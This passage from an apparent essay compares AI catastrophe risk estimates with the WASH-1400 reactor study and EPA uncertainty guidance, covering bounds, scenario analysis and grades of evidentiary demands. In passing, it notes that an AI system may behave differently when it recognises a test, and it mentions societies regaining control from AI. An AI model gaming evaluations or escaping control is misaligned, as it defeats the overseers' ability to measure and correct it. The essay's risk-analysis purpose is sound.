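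*WASH-1400* (1981), a *Nuclear Technology* paper named after the study's report number, made this kind of comparison using records from American commercial reactors, similar reactors worldwide and the US Navy. It concluded that the study's median could be too low by at most a factor of four. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* judged that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high. It agreed with the Lewis panel about the error bars, which it considered too small by a factor of 13.

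Records of parts were useful sooner than records of whole accidents. A test at a reactor in Germany had found its emergency shutdown system out of order. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, or 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, such a fault lasts two weeks on average before somebody finds it, so the system would be unavailable for a fraction

0.0015 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006

of the time. Lewis and colleagues noted that this was four to five times the study's estimate. One recorded fault had corrected part of the calculation, and nobody had to wait for a core to melt.

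The study's ranking of the sources of risk also held up better than its estimate of the total risk. It had identified small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important contributors, and the panel complained that regulators weren't acting on this. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a combination of all three partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

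### What AI lacks that reactors had

A hundred reactors accumulate a hundred reactor-years of experience every year. There is only one human civilisation, so ten years with advanced AI and no catastrophe would give a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 26 percent on the annual probability of catastrophe. This calculation assumes a constant risk, but each new generation of AI systems may change it.

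Engineers also designed and understood the parts of a reactor, and could record when those parts failed. AI developers have test records that bear on the earlier premises, but an AI system, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Nobody has a record of societies trying to regain control from AI systems. The final outcome also depends on how technology develops and how governments respond, which a wiring diagram can't show.

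Finally, a core melt leaves people alive to study it. Engineers could even fix problems before an accident. The study found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and by 1978 engineers had dealt with it in the affected reactors.

Despite these advantages, Rasmussen's team greatly understated its uncertainty about reactors, and the Lewis panel rejected its uncertainty factor of five. Carlsmith's high-end inputs gave a total of about 40 percent, eight times his published estimate. That factor is not much larger than the one the panel rejected, and he had far less data, so an auditor should not treat 40 percent as an upper limit.

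### What the EPA allows when numbers fail

Under Principle 10, analysts who lack objective measures may describe uncertainty in words and rank its sources by importance, or they may work through a few plausible scenarios. According to EPA guidance, even a quantitative model will generally yield qualitative insights.

For AI, a ranking could begin with premises 3 and 5, which produce the widest spread in Carlsmith's total. A ranking can be correct even when the absolute figures are wrong. If every estimate is ten times too high, for example, the order and ratios stay the same. But errors that affect some items more than others make a ranking unreliable, which is why the NRC allowed relative comparisons only between sufficiently similar cases.

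Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to a single number when data were scarce. Ferson illustrated this approach by asking members of a mailing list for risk analysts to multiply two quantities, knowing only that one was between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the range from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third suggested a probabilistic method, usually a Monte Carlo simulation, which makes values near the middle look more likely than the extremes, although nothing in the question supports that. Ferson allows that such a distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, so a Bayesian could use one in an AI estimate, but only as a statement of belief.

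Scenarios can sometimes settle a decision without any probability for the scenarios themselves. Take the example in which the risk is 0.9 percent if alignment is easy and 15.1 percent if it is hard. Suppose that a precaution would cut the risk by a tenth, and that it costs as much as 0.05 percentage points of extra risk would. It saves 0.09 points in the easy case and 1.51 in the hard one, so it is worth taking either way. If it cost 0.5 points, it would be worth taking only if the hard case had a probability w of at least

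0.09(1 − w) + 1.51w = 0.5, or w = 29 percent.

People would still disagree about w, but they would only need to decide whether it was above or below 29 percent, which is easier than agreeing on the total risk. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines calculated probabilities with qualitative engineering judgment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, risk studies can also help evaluate how significant an event is, such as the discovery that an emergency pump has been broken for some time. A model of AI risk could do the same for an incident like the one at AISI, even if nobody trusted its estimate of the total risk.

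### Why compliance does not make an estimate accurate

Two analysts could each publish a six-premise model with every input, a sensitivity analysis and a full discussion of dependence, and still reach estimates of 0.1 percent and 20 percent for the same outcome and date. Both models could satisfy all eight Conditions, yet a government that relied on the wrong one could make a serious mistake. The EPA also never meant the Conditions to cover dose-response in humans, the part of an assessment that most resembles the harm from AI.

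When two authors give different probabilities for a catastrophe, the outcome would not settle which of them was right, since both allow that it may or may not happen. Horse-racing odds are accurate because horses at 4 to 1 win about a fifth of their races, but a single event has no such frequency. A reader can check whether a document complies with the EPA's standards by going through it, but not whether a single probability in it is accurate.

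Poor reporting doesn't prove a number wrong. The Lewis panel found the reactor study "inscrutable", but when an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the study's findings might be right with no way to measure whether they were, he said that was exactly so.

Good reporting helps critics find mistakes. The control rod calculation caused more uproar than any other part of the study's statistics, although it was no more important to the conclusions. Lewis and colleagues explain that it was unusually well defined, so critics could show what was wrong with it. On vaguer questions, each side could only insist that the other was mistaken.

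### Grades for the demands that look impossible

| Demand | Grade if taken literally | What the EPA asks | Grade for what the EPA asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of the final outcome | Fails in principle | A discussion of how well the data represent the case | Needs new work |
| Goodness of fit for the final outcome | Not applicable | The same | Not applicable |
| Variability of the final outcome (Principles 7 and 8) | Not applicable | Separation from uncertainty where possible | Not applicable |
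| A complete list of routes to catastrophe (Principle 10) | Fails in principle | Disclosure of what the analysis leaves out | Met by Carlsmith |
| A score for a forecast of extinction that comes true | Fails in principle | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Agreement between assessors | Needs new work | A calculation that others can reproduce | Met by Carlsmith's 5 percent and the tournament |
| Adequate data for premise 5 and the final outcome | Fails in principle | The same, in the proviso | Fails in principle |
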